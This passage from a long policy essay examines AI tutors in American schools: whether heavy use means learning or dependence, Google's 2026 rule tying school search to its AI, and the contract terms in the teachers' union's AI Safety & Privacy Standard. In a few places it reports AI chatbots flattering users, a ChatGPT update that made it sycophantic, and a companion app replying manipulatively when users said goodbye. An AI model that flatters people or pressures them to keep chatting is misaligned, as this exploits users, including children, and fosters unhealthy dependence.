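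This gives providers an honest reason to pursue engagement, since students can't benefit from exercises or a tutor they never use. AI for Education's *Real Talk About GenAI Applications in Education* reports that large studies found gains among students who used Khan Academy for 18 hours a year, but that only 5 percent of students used it that much. Meyer's *RIP Khanmigo & Edtech Industry Dreams of AI Tutors* adds that the measured effect shrank to almost nothing when Khan Academy included lighter users in a later study. Heavy users may also be more motivated to begin with, so some of their gains might have happened anyway.

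Getting students to use a product more does not always help them learn. In an experiment cited in *One Click Away*, human tutors encouraged children in American elementary schools to use a reading software program. The children used it more, but their reading scores did not improve. Even raising use can be difficult. In January 2026, Khanmigo began opening by default in the Tennessee schools, and students sent no more messages than before.

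Chalkbeat describes a stricter design that Oreopoulos and colleagues tried in the same district. Students had to answer each problem correctly before moving on, and an AI helper appeared without their asking. They worked more slowly than students without the helper but got more answers right. A week later, they did slightly better on a test without AI, although the difference could have been due to chance. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology that makes a good tutor can also make a student's life easier, "but making your life easier equals less effort, less learning."

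A trial in Taiwan used students' conversations with a chatbot to improve their practice rather than prolong it. The Hechinger Report describes how nearly 800 high school students learned the programming language Python with an AI tutor that withheld answers. Half worked through a fixed series of problems. For the other half, software set each problem's difficulty based on the student's performance and conversations with the tutor. After five months, the second group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than the first on a final exam taken without AI. Both groups had the same tutor, so the trial shows the value of choosing suitable problems rather than of having a chatbot.

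Some trials have found larger gains. *One Click Away* cites one in which students at 11 schools in Ghana used a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp twice a week during school time and gained about 0.36 standard deviations. Because the schools scheduled the sessions, the trial does not show how many students would have used the tutor by choice.

### Telling useful engagement from dependence

Engagement helps students learn when they can do more on their own afterward. Students are dependent when they rely on the tool for something they could have managed themselves. Both can produce the same number of messages, so a school has to find out what students can do without the tool.

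The simplest measure of dependence is the one used in Turkey, which compares the unaided scores of students who had the tool with those of similar students who did not. A school could repeat the test some weeks later to see whether the difference lasts. Without a comparison group, it could not tell dependence from ordinary difficulty, because a student who fails without help might have failed even without ever having used the tool. A district that gives every student the tutor at once has no such group. It could create one by introducing the tutor in randomly chosen classes first.

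To measure persistence, a school could switch the tutor off in some classes for a week and compare how many problems students skip and how long they try before giving up. The first day's results might exaggerate the effect, since students may be annoyed at losing a tool they expected to use. Liu and colleagues partly accounted for this in their second experiment by also removing a sidebar of worked examples from people who had no AI.

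Beginners need a lot of help, so frequent requests alone don't show dependence. But as a student keeps practicing a skill, requests for help should fall and unaided correct answers should rise. If requests stay high and unaided answers don't improve, the student may be depending on the tutor. Khan Academy's software already records both. A provider whose renewal depends on usage would have little reason to advertise that its students needed it less each month, even though this could be the best evidence that the product works.

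A school could also learn from the content of messages by tracking how often students ask for an explanation and how often they ask for the answer. It should be cautious about making this a target, because a provider could raise the share of requests for explanations by adding a button that sends one. Nearly a quarter of the Tennessee messages were already clicks on suggested prompts.

Reliance on a chatbot for company is harder to judge. OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, but they may have turned to it more because they were already lonely or troubled. A school could look for long conversations unrelated to lessons, especially late at night, though that would mean monitoring private conversations and could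 discourage students from seeking help.

Chats that continue after a goodbye are easier to interpret, because the student has already said that he or she wants to stop. A district could ask its provider how often students keep chatting after saying goodbye, and could also test the tutor with scripted farewells, as De Freitas and colleagues did with companion apps. Someone would still have to read a sample of the replies to distinguish a tutor that offers one last practice problem from one that says it will be lonely.

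## August to December 2026: Google ties search to AI in schools

A school needs to be able to switch off an AI tool if it suspects that its students rely on it too heavily. In late 2026, Google came into conflict with several large American school districts over this, after announcing that schools could not use its search engine without its AI features.

Google is by far the largest supplier of technology to American schools. It says 150 million students and teachers worldwide use Google Classroom, its service for assigning and collecting schoolwork (ABC News, *Google will cut off search access for students*, 2026). According to a lawsuit against the company, about 80 percent of US classrooms have Chromebooks.

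### From August to December

In June 2026 Google announced that it would open its chatbot, Gemini, to all students, and in August it turned Gemini on for many students who used Google Classroom. Google told administrators that the Gemini tab in Classroom was on by default for students of every age but would stay off where a school had already turned it off. According to Education Week, Google argued that the June announcement had given schools time to prepare and that administrators could turn Gemini off at any time. But a district that missed the announcement over the summer would have given its students a chatbot without deciding to.

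In September, New York City and Los Angeles, the country's two largest school districts, announced one-year moratoriums on students' use of generative AI, which writes text or makes images on request. Los Angeles had already disabled Google's AI Mode, which answers searches conversationally, on students' school-issued devices, according to ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026). Teachers and other staff kept access to it. In late October, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked Google to explain its research, Keith (2026) reported in *Hawley, Blumenthal Press Google on AI Risks in Schools*.

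On November 3 Google reversed the August default. Chris Phillips, who runs its education business, announced in *Designing responsible AI for learning* (2026) that Gemini, Gemini in Classroom, Gemini Notebook and Google Search would be off for K-12 students until administrators turned them on. Google also said that schools opting out of its AI tools would lose search.

Senator Edward Markey said this put schools in an "impossible position," according to CBS News' *Google faces mounting backlash for controversial AI school policy* (2026). A photograph in Associated Press' *Google Faces Lawsuit From Parents Over AI in Schools* (2026) shows students, teachers and parents protesting across the street from a Google office in Chicago on November 11. *A big fight over a little box of text* (Altavena, 2026) lists Chicago's school district among those resisting the change.

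Los Angeles went further that month and disabled AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google's search results, on school-issued devices. The change appeared over a weekend, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI can't be separated from Search* (2026). The district, which has half a million students, made no formal announcement, and a campaigner quoted in PBS News' *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access* (2026) said the change took parents and students by surprise.

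On December 1, parents from eight states sued Google in federal court in Texas. They asked only for an order removing Gemini from Google's education products, not for money. The same day, nearly 40 members of Congress, led by three Democrats, asked the Department of Justice and the FTC to investigate, as Charles (2026) reported in *Dem Lawmakers Accuse Google of Strong-Arming Schools and Demand a Federal Investigation*.

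### What administrators can switch off

Administrators have been able to turn Gemini off throughout this period, but search has been harder to control. Google's *Turn Search and Assistant on or off for users* explains that turning the search service off only disconnects it from a student's account. Google then stops saving searches to the account, but the student can still search and still gets AI Overviews, much like someone who has not signed in.

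Under the new rule, students whose schools have left search off will not be able to use it at all. They will see a message from the school that search is unavailable, according to *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI* (McNeal, 2026). Students may therefore blame their school for a choice that Google set up.

| Feature | Autumn 2026 | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Classroom | On unless administrators turn it off | Off unless administrators turn it on |
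| Google Search | Available even with the account's search service off | Off unless administrators turn it on |
| AI Overviews | No switch from Google; Los Angeles blocked them | Included with search |
| Personalized search recommendations | Administrators can disable them for students under 18 | No change announced |

The change is due in 2027. Google has not set a date but has promised schools more details "in the coming months", according to *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools* (Schwartz, 2026). The timing matters to New York and Los Angeles, whose moratoriums should last until about September 2027. If Google makes the change in January, both districts will have to give up its search engine, find a way around the AI or break their own rules. If it waits until the summer, the moratoriums will nearly be over.

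Reports differ on how much AI a school must accept to keep search. CBS News' *Google to end search access for schools that block its AI tools* (2026) says schools will lose search if they decline Google's AI tools in general. Ross (2026), an educator, in *How Will Google’s New AI Search Policy Affect Schools?*, understood the products to have separate controls, so that a district could turn search on and leave the Gemini chatbot off. In Charles's account, too, only the AI features inside search come with it. That reading fits Google's explanation that it cannot take AI out of search, which would not be a reason to require a separate chatbot. If Ross and Charles are right, a school could keep search while refusing Gemini in Classroom, but it would have to accept the AI summaries in search.

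Jiang (2026) pointed out in *Google's New Rules Hand Schools Hard Choices About AI and Search* that the new default makes every district choose. Districts that did nothing in August got a chatbot, but those that do nothing in 2027 will lose their search engine, and teachers will probably complain immediately. An administrator who has not thought much about AI could easily turn search back on just to end the complaints.

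### Google's reasons and the objections

Google presents the rule as giving schools more control. Phillips wrote that the company had listened to schools, teachers, researchers and policymakers, and that administrators should manage AI in their classrooms. He has a point, because schools will have to opt in to Gemini instead of opting out, and turning search off will finally keep students away from AI Overviews. Google argues that schools cannot have search without AI because the two are "deeply integrated," as quoted in the headline of TechRadar's *‘Search and AI are deeply integrated’*.

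In November Google also planned to begin piloting Guided Learning in search at some American schools. If a student pastes in a physics problem or asks for help writing a book report, the software is supposed to recognize this as homework and lead the student through it in steps without giving the answer. This could avoid some of the harm that Bastani and colleagues found with a plain chatbot in Turkey. But the software has to recognize homework first, and Google said it would do this only for "certain types."

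District officials mainly object to losing a choice they had already made. Kelly Gonez, a member of the Los Angeles school board, called the rule a "very cynical effort" to hold districts hostage, according to Merod (2026), in *How are schools responding to Google’s AI Search controversy?*. Gonez also thought the timing was no coincidence, since the two largest districts had just restricted AI. Jack Kelanic, the district's chief information officer, more mildly described the change as embedding AI more deeply in Google's education products, and said to applause that the district did not have to stay with them.

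The members of Congress treated the rule as a competition problem. They asked the Department of Justice to investigate whether Google was using a search monopoly to entrench its AI products and protect that monopoly. They also argued that Google was using its position in search to gain an advantage over the many companies that offer schools AI tutoring. In a separate letter, they asked Google's chief executive to let students search without AI and to explain how the company protects them from emotional dependence and lower grades.

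The Los Angeles district reportedly used an outside company's app to block AI Overviews, so students there can now search Google without seeing them. The districts object to these written answers, not to how Google ranks web pages, and Los Angeles has removed them without Google's help. The block does not disprove Google's claim that search and AI are inseparable, because a search engine can also use AI to interpret queries and rank results, which the app does not affect.

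If the parents won their lawsuit, even a district that likes Gemini would lose it, whereas Gonez and Kelanic want each district to decide for itself whether to use it. Google said in a statement that it would review the lawsuit's claims and that it builds tools to support learning, "not maximize screen time or engagement."

### Common Sense Media's tests

Much of the concern about AI in search, as opposed to the Gemini chatbot, is about failures like those found by Common Sense Media, which rates media and technology for children. It tested AI Overviews and AI Mode together and gave them its worst rating, "Unacceptable Risk." According to its *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools*, the features completed all 180 homework assignments that testers tried. They also failed in all five categories of severe harm, for example by missing signs that a user might be suicidal.

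The homework result is probably not luck. By a standard rule of thumb, a tool that completes 180 randomly chosen assignments without a failure has a true failure rate below about 2 percent. That estimate holds only if the 180 assignments resembled what teachers usually set. Students would find it harder to hand over to a search engine assignments such as interviewing a grandparent or explaining their work aloud.

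The test also measured what the software will do when asked, not how often students ask or what they learn afterward. Students could already find many worked answers through ordinary search, so a fair comparison would include how many of the 180 assignments they could have copied from a list of links. That number would probably be lower, because an AI can also answer questions a teacher has just made up.

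Failing a category does not show how often the AI gave a bad answer, and the safety failures are more serious if they are common. AI Mode and AI Overviews may also have performed differently from each other. A district such as Los Angeles, which disabled AI Mode first, would want to know how much risk remained with AI Overviews alone. Guided Learning could change the homework result in particular, but Common Sense Media appears to have run its tests before Google began piloting it in search.

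Common Sense Media also wrote that no parent, administrator or student could turn off the AI in search. Google's instructions to administrators support this for the company's own settings, but Los Angeles later showed that a district could block the summaries by other means.

### A tie between two products

Google's rule resembles tying, because a school that wants Google's search has to accept its AI. The tie also seems to be partly technical, because Google has built the AI summaries into the search page. The rule is not an exclusive contract, because it does not stop schools from using another company's search engine or AI tutor.

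Google's lawyers could argue that search and AI are a single product. American courts usually test this by asking whether enough customers want the two things separately. The moratoriums and the Los Angeles block suggest that some large districts want search without generative AI, although schools are a small part of the search market. Courts also ask whether the company has power over the first product, and a federal judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The legality of the school rule would also depend on how much it harms Google's rivals in AI, which nobody has yet measured.

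Suppose, using invented figures, that a district considers Google's search engine worth $4 per student per year more than the best alternative, and thinks the AI features do $3 worth of harm. It will turn search on and accept AI that it would rather not have. A second district that values search the same but puts the harm at $6 will give up Google's search engine. Without the tie, both would keep the search engine and turn off the AI. Google therefore gains AI users in districts with mild objections and loses search users in districts with strong ones.

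If an outside app could block the summaries for $1 per student, both districts would come out $3 ahead of using the alternative search engine. The first would come out only $1 ahead if it accepted the AI, and the second could now keep Google. A cheap block would therefore undo most of the tie's effect, as long as it kept working.

Tying can also weaken the incentive to make the AI good for students. Normally, a school that finds an AI tool useless or harmful can turn it off, and the provider loses users. If turning off the AI also means losing search, many schools will put up with a worse tool. An exclusive contract that is hard to leave has a similar effect. Public criticism may replace some of the lost pressure. Google reversed its August default within about three months, although no district had a contract requiring it to.

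### What a district would have to replace

Google did not say that schools refusing AI would lose Chromebooks, Docs or Classroom. A district that lost only search could use another search engine, and ABC News reports that schools are considering this. Ross points out that they would have to check each alternative's AI features, privacy practices and compatibility with their other systems. A district could switch and find that the new search engine also generates AI answers. Older students might also lose the ability to save articles to a library in Google Scholar, Google's search engine for academic papers, because that feature requires Google's search service to be on.

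No district seems to have published an estimate of the cost of switching, which depends heavily on what the district replaces. As a rough example, suppose a district of 50,000 students needs 400 hours of staff time, at $60 an hour, to test a new search engine and set it up on every laptop. That would cost $24,000, or about 48 cents per student. Replacing every Chromebook at $300 each would cost $15 million, or $75 per student per year over four years, not including the cost of moving students' files and retraining teachers.

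A district is therefore only weakly locked in to Google's search engine, which limits how much pressure the November rule can apply by itself. But the district may be strongly locked in to Google's laptops and classroom software. Kelanic's remark that Los Angeles is not bound to Google is more believable for search than for its other products. If Google tied AI to Classroom or Docs in the same way, far fewer districts could refuse.

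### What Google gains

Google includes Gemini in every edition of its school software at no extra charge, and says it does not use students' Gemini chats to improve its AI models. The lawmakers' complaint that Google was spending taxpayers' money to experiment on students is therefore hard to apply to Gemini itself, though districts do pay for Chromebooks.

Google may gain more information about students. In November it began introducing a setting that saves signed-in students' searches, the AI's responses, uploaded files and approximate location, according to Google's *History and Personalization in Search services for Workspace for Education users*. Another setting uses saved activity to tailor results, for example by basing a science explanation on a student's past searches. Google says it does not train generative AI on this history. Students can turn the history off, but an administrator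 can do so for them only by turning off the search service. If Google uses the same switch to enforce its new rule, districts will no longer be able to stop the record-keeping without blocking search.

People can only guess why Google insists on keeping the two together. *Why is Google cutting off Search from AI-free schools?* (Carrillo, 2026) reported that parents and educators were wondering about the company's motives. The parents suing Google blame a pursuit of market share and profit. Google's internal presentation from 2020, which described schools as a way to bring children into its ecosystem, makes that plausible, but it predates Gemini by years. The lawmakers suspect that Google wants to protect search from AI rivals, which would make sense if students are starting to ask chatbots what they used to look up.

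Gonez's theory that Google was retaliating against New York and Los Angeles rests on the order of events. Google announced the rule about two months after the two districts acted. But it had faced complaints since August about turning Gemini on by default, and it made a concession on that point in the same announcement. The timing is consistent with retaliation, a concession or a mix of both.

A more mundane explanation is that Google does not want to build and maintain a separate search engine for schools. Saving on computing is unlikely to be the reason, because searches without AI summaries should be cheaper to run. How Google treats the Los Angeles block may offer some evidence. Google would have a reason to interfere with an app that a district pays for to hide the summaries if it wants students to get used to its AI, but not if it only wants to avoid extra engineering.

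## 2025–2026: contract terms written for AI in schools

The districts that objected to Google's choices in 2026 apparently had no contract term they could enforce. That September, the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the second-largest teachers' union in the United States, published terms that a district can add to its contract with an AI company. The terms come from the *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), an agreement between AI companies and the National Academy for AI Instruction, a teacher training center that the union set up in New York. Microsoft signed the Standard on September 7, and Anthropic joined in November. ABC News' *Microsoft commits to sweeping AI privacy rules for students* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in September it was discussing a similar agreement and that Google did not say whether it would offer one.

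Companies that sign must follow ten principles. Most deal with privacy and security, but a few affect what a company can gain when students use its product more or when a school finds it hard to leave.

### Do districts have to opt in?

Reports conflicted on whether a district must act to get these protections. *Microsoft's move in the AI school debate* (Gioino, 2026) reported that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said they would take effect on November 1 for every district the company works with, whether or not the district acted. *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (Sparks, 2026) also reported that they would apply to existing contracts from that date. But K-12 Dive's *Teachers unions announce AI safety agreement with Microsoft* (2026) and Microsoft's own fact sheet, *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*, described them as terms that districts could add.

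The principles Microsoft signed apply only to what a company provides to a school customer "who has opted in to the principles," and a district can enforce them once they are in its own agreement. The company has 90 days from signing to make the terms available on request, which gave Microsoft until December 6. Smith may have meant that Microsoft would treat every district the same way from November, since handling data differently for a few customers would be awkward. A district that had not added the terms would still have no contractual right to that treatment.

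Few districts have added Microsoft's terms so far. Keierleber reported on December 2 in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* that about two dozen had expressed interest. That is fewer than one in 500 of the more than 13,000 school districts in the United States, although Microsoft had been offering the terms for only a month.

Anthropic's case is less clear. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Teachers unions, Anthropic sign binding AI safety and privacy pact for schools* (2026), which relied on the union's account, reported that the Standard "automatically applies" to Anthropic's existing agreements with districts that use Claude for Teachers. Modan's *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* (2026) reported the same. Yet the agreement between Anthropic and the National Academy for AI Instruction contains the same opt-in wording as Microsoft's. Anthropic may have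 decided to go further than the wording requires, but a careful district would ask for written confirmation.

Teachers who sign up on their own are less protected, because the Standard covers educational institutions that license a product. Claude for Teachers has been free to verified American teachers since July 2026. According to Sparks, Anthropic clarified in August that a teacher who uploads students' work without the district's approval might break federal student-privacy law. Edmodo had a similar problem, because any teacher could open an account without asking the district.

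### Products outside the Standard

The Standard covers generative AI products that a company designs and markets mainly for education. It excludes general-purpose products for search, communication and office work, even when schools license them. If Google signed, the Standard still wouldn't cover its search engine or the AI summaries in it. It might not cover Microsoft's general assistant, Copilot, either, depending on whether the version sold to schools counts as mainly educational. California's student-privacy law has much the same gap.

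Principle 9 forbids companies from activating major new features in covered products without giving notice and a way for administrators to manage them. This might not have prevented Google from turning on Gemini in August, because Google had given notice and administrators could turn it off. Features that act for a student outside the company's own systems, for example by sending a message or buying something, must stay off until an administrator turns them on.

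### Training on students' data

Principle 1 bars a company from using students' or teachers' data to train, benchmark or otherwise improve any AI model. The ban covers prompts, replies and "behavioral signals," and continues after the contract ends. It has an exception for safety and security, such as improving software that detects signs of self-harm. The academy can ask a senior officer to confirm in writing each year that the company has complied.

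This would rule out applying Chai's method, which trains a model to predict which replies will keep users chatting, to students' conversations. It would also rule out training on students' thumbs-up ratings. An exclusive contract would no longer give a company a private supply of training data, so companies would have one less reason to seek one.

Principle 1 restricts whose data a company can learn from, but not what it trains the model to do. A company could therefore train a model on ratings from its adult customers and then supply that model to schools. The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users could have reached students this way without breaching the clause.

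De-identified telemetry is another gap. The Standard defines it as technical and operational data that nobody can reasonably link to a student or teacher. A company may use it for "product improvements," but not to train generative models, profile students or make "behavioral inference," which the Standard does not define. Suppose a company gives two versions of a tutor to different schools and counts how many sessions each produces. If those counts are telemetry, the company could keep the version that students used more, much as OpenAI released the version of ChatGPT that people returned to most. A district could object that this involves behavioral inference, but it is unclear whether the objection would succeed.

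Evidence of learning would be harder for the company to use. Students' grades, their prompts and the replies they receive are student data, which a company may not use for research or product development. Khan Academy compared versions of Khanmigo partly by checking whether students solved the next problem without help. A company bound by the Standard might not be able to run that test, and removing students' names might not help, because Principle 1 also covers de-identified data derived from their work. The Standard could therefore make it easier for a company to increase a product's usage than to improve its teaching. A district could probably run the comparison itself, since the data belong to the district and its students.

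De-identified data can also be re-identified. Sparks imagines a student with dyslexia who writes about a family fight on vacation in Maine, while a teacher separately asks an AI tool for help with a letter to a child whose parents decided to divorce after a vacation there. Together, the two could identify the student. Studies have found that AI models can often re-identify people from anonymized data, though none of the studies Sparks describes used student data.

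Principle 3 prohibits selling students' data or using it for advertising. Like the earlier privacy rules, it does not expressly ban advertising that does not use their data, such as an advertisement shown to every student.

### Companion features and time spent

Principle 4 comes closer to limiting engagement than any earlier rule on school software. It prohibits companies from offering features that imitate a companion or a relationship if they are "designed to foster emotional attachment or dependency", to hold students' attention longer than their work needs, to simulate friendship, or to encourage students to reveal sensitive information.

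Read literally, the clause's words about keeping students engaged apply only to companion-style and relationship-oriented features. The clause probably does not cover a prize wheel or a reward for logging in five days in a row, which can prolong use without simulating friendship. A court could read the clause more broadly. Every page of the Standard carries the motto "When in doubt, protect the student," and ABC News summarized the clause as banning both AI companions and features meant to hold students' attention.

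A district would also have to prove what a feature was "designed to" do. The flattering version of ChatGPT seems to have resulted from training and testing, without anyone intending to make users dependent. When a company does intend to prolong use, the best evidence is usually in its internal messages, and Google's became public only because school districts sued. The Standard requires companies to publish their products' capabilities and limitations, but not to explain why they added a feature or which figures they used to choose it.

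The Standard also doesn't define how much time a learning task requires. If a student finishes the assigned problems and the tutor offers another, that may be good teaching, since a student who is behind may need the practice, or it may be a way to increase usage time. Channel One's limit of two minutes of commercials was much easier to check.

A clause about what the tutor does would be easier to enforce than one about what the company intended. A district could, for example, require that the tutor never pressure a student who says goodbye, and then test it with scripted farewells. If a tutor gave manipulative replies 13.5 percent of the time, as Chai's app did, a test of 20 goodbyes would catch at least one about 94 percent of the time, assuming each reply was independent. If 200 goodbyes produced no manipulative replies, the district could be fairly confident that the true rate was below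 1.5 percent.

Other parts of the Standard let schools limit use without having to prove anything. Administrators must be able to turn products on or off by grade, age and purpose. Students must be able to see and erase what an AI product stores about them, and to use it with memory switched off. Without memory, a chatbot could feel less personal to returning students, but it would also lose the information about past mistakes that helped Khanmigo teach. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory favors simple restrictions like these when performance is hard to measure.

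### Leaving a provider

Principle 9 lets a district export its data free of charge at any time, in a format that other products can read. The company must keep the export available for at least 30 days after the agreement ends, and may not impose "technical, contractual, or other barriers" that make switching materially harder or more expensive.

The ban on contractual barriers could matter most. In Aghion and Bolton's model, a supplier keeps a cheaper rival out by charging the buyer a penalty for leaving. The ban would presumably forbid such a penalty. It is less clear whether it would forbid a refund like the one Portland would have owed for leaving its soft-drink contract early. A district could argue that such a refund makes leaving too expensive, even if it is not strictly a penalty.

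A district cannot use the clause to end its contract at will, and one with a three-year license may have to pay for all three years unless the company commits a serious breach and does not fix it. A district can also end a subscription without penalty if it objects to a new subcontractor that would handle the district's data and the company cannot resolve the objection.

Exporting data also removes only part of the cost of switching, because teachers still have to learn the new product. If a district of 50,000 students has 2,500 teachers, and each spends four hours learning a new AI product at $60 an hour, their time costs $600,000, or $12 per student. No contract term can eliminate that cost, though a district could ask the new company to pay for the training.

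A company can leave more easily than many districts can. It may withdraw from the Standard on 60 days' written notice, and the agreement lasts two years unless both sides renew it. The bans on selling data or using it for training still apply after the company leaves, and it probably could not cancel terms already in a district's own contract by withdrawing. The 60-day exit therefore poses the most risk to districts that never opted in. For districts that did, the company could still refuse the terms at the next renewal.

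Anthropic's ordinary school terms are sometimes stricter than the Standard on data handling. Its *U.S. K-12 Data Processing Agreement* (2026), which took effect in July, requires the company to report a security breach within 48 hours and, with some exceptions, to delete a district's data within 30 days of the contract's end. The Standard allows 72 hours for the report and up to 180 days for deletion. It does not replace stronger protections a district already has, so a district can keep the better term in each case. The July agreement covers only data, so it has no equivalent of the clause on companion features.

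### Audits, cure periods and damages

The Standard requires outside certification of a company's security, privacy and management of AI. Microsoft did not have the AI management certificate when it signed, and expects to get it by the end of 2027, almost 16 months into the two-year term. These audits check whether a company has procedures and follows them, so they would not ordinarily show whether a chatbot keeps students talking.

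A district that has adopted the terms can end its contract over a serious breach that the company fails to fix, and it can seek damages. The Standard sets no amount, so the district would have to rely on its own contract or the law and show what the breach cost it. That might be possible after a data breach that forced the district to hire lawyers and notify families, but it is much harder to put a dollar value on 20 extra minutes a student spent chatting.

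PepsiCo solved a similar problem in its contract with the University of California, Berkeley, which cuts the sponsorship fee automatically when sales fall short, so nobody has to prove a loss. A district could also use automatic deductions, such as 5 percent of the yearly fee for each failed test of the tutor's behavior.

Before the academy can remove a company from the Standard, it must give the company a "reasonable under the circumstances" amount of time to correct the problem. It cannot remove a company that is working diligently on a fix just because the fix is unfinished. Security flaws have firmer deadlines, and the company must fix the most serious ones found in testing within 30 days. The academy, the union or a district can also go to court immediately to stop serious ongoing harm.

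A company that loses its place must stop advertising that it meets the Standard and disclose the removal on its website. Smith had some faith in such publicity, telling Gioino that "sunshine transparency" was the best medicine. How much removal hurts a company will depend on how many districts come to require the Standard in their purchases.

The company must also defend the academy and the union, and pay any damages, if a district or user sues them over its product. This protects the union from liability for products it did not make, but it also means a mistaken endorsement would cost the union less.

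### Price, exclusivity and payment

The Standard does not govern the price of an AI product, how the company earns its money or whether a district may agree to use that product exclusively. A very long exclusive contract might conflict with the ban on barriers to switching, but a fee for each message or a discount for districts whose students log in often would not. A district could therefore adopt all ten principles and still pay its provider in a way that rewards use.

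Principle 8 comes closest to a rule on payment. It requires a company to offer every student the same features, and a student may not buy extra ones within the school's subscription. If Prodigy had been an AI product under these terms, it could not have let paying students gain levels faster than classmates on the same school subscription. It could probably still have sold parents a separate subscription for home use.

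The union had reasons to leave price out. Districts differ in what they can afford, and competing companies that agreed on common payment terms might have violated competition law. But the result resembles the 2006 agreement on soft drinks, which changed what schools sold but left each district and bottler to set commissions.

### Objections and replies

Josh Golin, who runs the campaign group Fairplay, called the safety provisions meaningful but told ABC News that they would work only if all the large companies signed. He worried most that a school would take good privacy terms as a reason to use the product. In Common Dreams' *As Congress Fails to Take Action on AI, AFT and Microsoft Reach*, he said the agreement avoids the question of whether students should use AI in school at all. Fairplay wants schools to stop using generative AI for five years until researchers can establish whether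 it is safe and useful.

Golin also said there was no evidence that AI products teach children effectively. That goes too far, because the Ghanaian trial of a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp found gains. But he is right that a company can meet the Standard with a product that teaches nothing. The Standard does require each company to pay for an independent study, within 12 months, of how well AI products used in schools work for different groups of students. The academy or a university chooses the researchers, and the company may not influence or delay publication. The study might measure learning, but it does not have to.

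Golin also objected to how the Standard would be enforced. He argued that schools are in no position to police these contracts and that this "should be the job of regulators." He wanted a law that state attorneys general and families could enforce in court, whereas the Standard lets only the academy, the union and the districts enforce it. A district with one technology employee is unlikely to sue Microsoft, and it may not even notice a breach, since most of what a company does with data happens on the company's own computers.

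Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who campaigned for the city's moratorium, told Keierleber that the Standard was "a giant nothingburger" that did not properly address what AI does to children's learning and well-being. Amelia Vance, a student privacy lawyer, pointed out that the Standard was far from the first industry-led effort of its kind.

Randi Weingarten, the AFT's president, agrees that there should be a law, but defends the contract as a substitute because neither Congress nor the states had acted. In the American Federation of Teachers' *AFT, UFT and Microsoft Announce ‘National AI Safety & Privacy Standard’*, she says that anything short of legally enforceable terms "is simply a wish list." Michael Mulgrew, who leads the union's New York City affiliate, added that the agreement lets districts end contracts and seek damages, powers they had lacked. Neither leader treats the Standard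 as a reason to have children use AI. Both supported New York's moratorium, and Weingarten has called for a ban on student-facing AI in elementary schools.

The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how the contract will affect the chances of a law. Golin fears it will persuade lawmakers that they needn't act. The drinks companies' voluntary limits did not prevent stricter federal limits, although those came eight years later.

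### The academy's funding

AI companies fund the academy that signed the Standard with them. They committed $23 million over five years, according to GPS Daily's *Major US teachers union teams up with AI giants*: $12.5 million from Microsoft, $10 million from OpenAI and $500,000 from Anthropic. Microsoft, which supplies 54 percent of the money, is also the first company the academy would have to discipline. The academy may hesitate to expel its largest donor, and outsiders would find it difficult to tell whether a long cure period was reasonable or lenient.

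The donors may also gain customers. The academy plans to train 400,000 teachers, so the donors are paying about $57.50 per teacher. A teacher who learns on one company's product may ask the district to buy it, or at least be less familiar with rival products. No clause in the Standard addresses this effect of the training.

The American Federation of Teachers (2025) says it controls the academy, calling it a "union-led model" in which union members shape the curriculum and test the tools. According to The Independent, educators design the training, the unions own the materials, and the training covers several companies' tools. This variety makes it harder for one donor to win teachers' loyalty, but it doesn't protect against a bias toward using AI in general.

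The union's conduct so far suggests that the money has not stopped it from acting against its donors' interests, since it supported moratoriums that keep many students off their products. The union can also remove a company from the Standard, and it has dues from 1.8 million members to fall back on. A breach of the terms by Microsoft would be a better test. Vance told Education Week (2025) that the funding was more meaningful than the pledges many companies were then making about AI education, because it was for a definite amount.

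### England's product standards

The Department for Education, which is responsible for schools in England, has written product standards rather than contract terms. It published safety expectations for generative AI in January 2025 and revised them a year later as product safety standards. The revision added sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation.

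The English standards cover some of what the union's terms leave out. A tutor that does students' thinking for them raises a concern under the standards even if it protects their data and never pretends to be a friend. But the standards are guidance, so they give a school no right to damages unless it writes them into its contract. A school that did so would have a better definition of a good product and a way to enforce it. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether students learn more, or become less dependent, with products that meet the standards.

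### Paying for results

A district could also make part of the fee depend on what students learn. In recent years some American districts, including Ector County in Texas, have signed such contracts with tutoring companies.

In the earlier example of an exclusive AI contract, the provider could improve its lessons for $5 per student but didn't, because the improvement raised the expected value of renewal by only $3.60 per student. If the district held back $24 of each student's $60 fee until the student reached a learning goal, and the improvement helped ten more students in every hundred reach it, the provider would earn an average of $2.40 more per student. The total gain of $6 would exceed the $5 cost, so the provider would make the improvement. Extra sessions that teach nothing would earn none of the $24, but they could still be profitable if officials looked at logins when deciding whether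 to renew.

The multitask problem remains, because the provider now has a reason to neglect whatever the goal omits. In 1970, a company paid to raise test scores in Texarkana, Arkansas, turned out to have put test questions into its lessons. A district therefore needs a test that the provider hasn't seen and doesn't administer, preferably one that students take without AI some weeks after the lessons.

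A contract that pays for student progress also needs a comparison group. Districts often give tutoring to students who have just done badly on a test, and some of them would do better next time without help. If 30 of every 100 students would have reached the goal anyway, the district in the example would pay $7.20 per student for progress the tutor did not cause. A provider might also concentrate on students close to the goal and ignore those far below it.

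The largest trial of tying companies' pay to students' test gains took place in the 1970–71 school year, when the federal Office of Economic Opportunity hired six companies to teach reading and mathematics in 18 districts. The students did no better overall than similar students in ordinary classes. The companies had only a year and much cruder technology than an AI tutor, so the result does not rule out success now. But it suggests that paying for learning isn't enough if the company doesn't know how to produce it. There seems to be no good comparison between the recent tutoring contracts and the same tutoring under an ordinary fee.

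### Which clauses address which incentives

| Incentive | Clause that addresses it | Evidence that such a clause works |
|---|---|---|
| Volume: earning more when students use or buy more | None in the union Standard | No direct test. Limits on which drinks schools could sell cut soda sales sharply while commissions continued |
| Attention: keeping students on the product longer | Principle 4, for companion-style features "designed to" do so | None yet for AI. Channel One's limit on commercials seems to have held, and teachers could time it |
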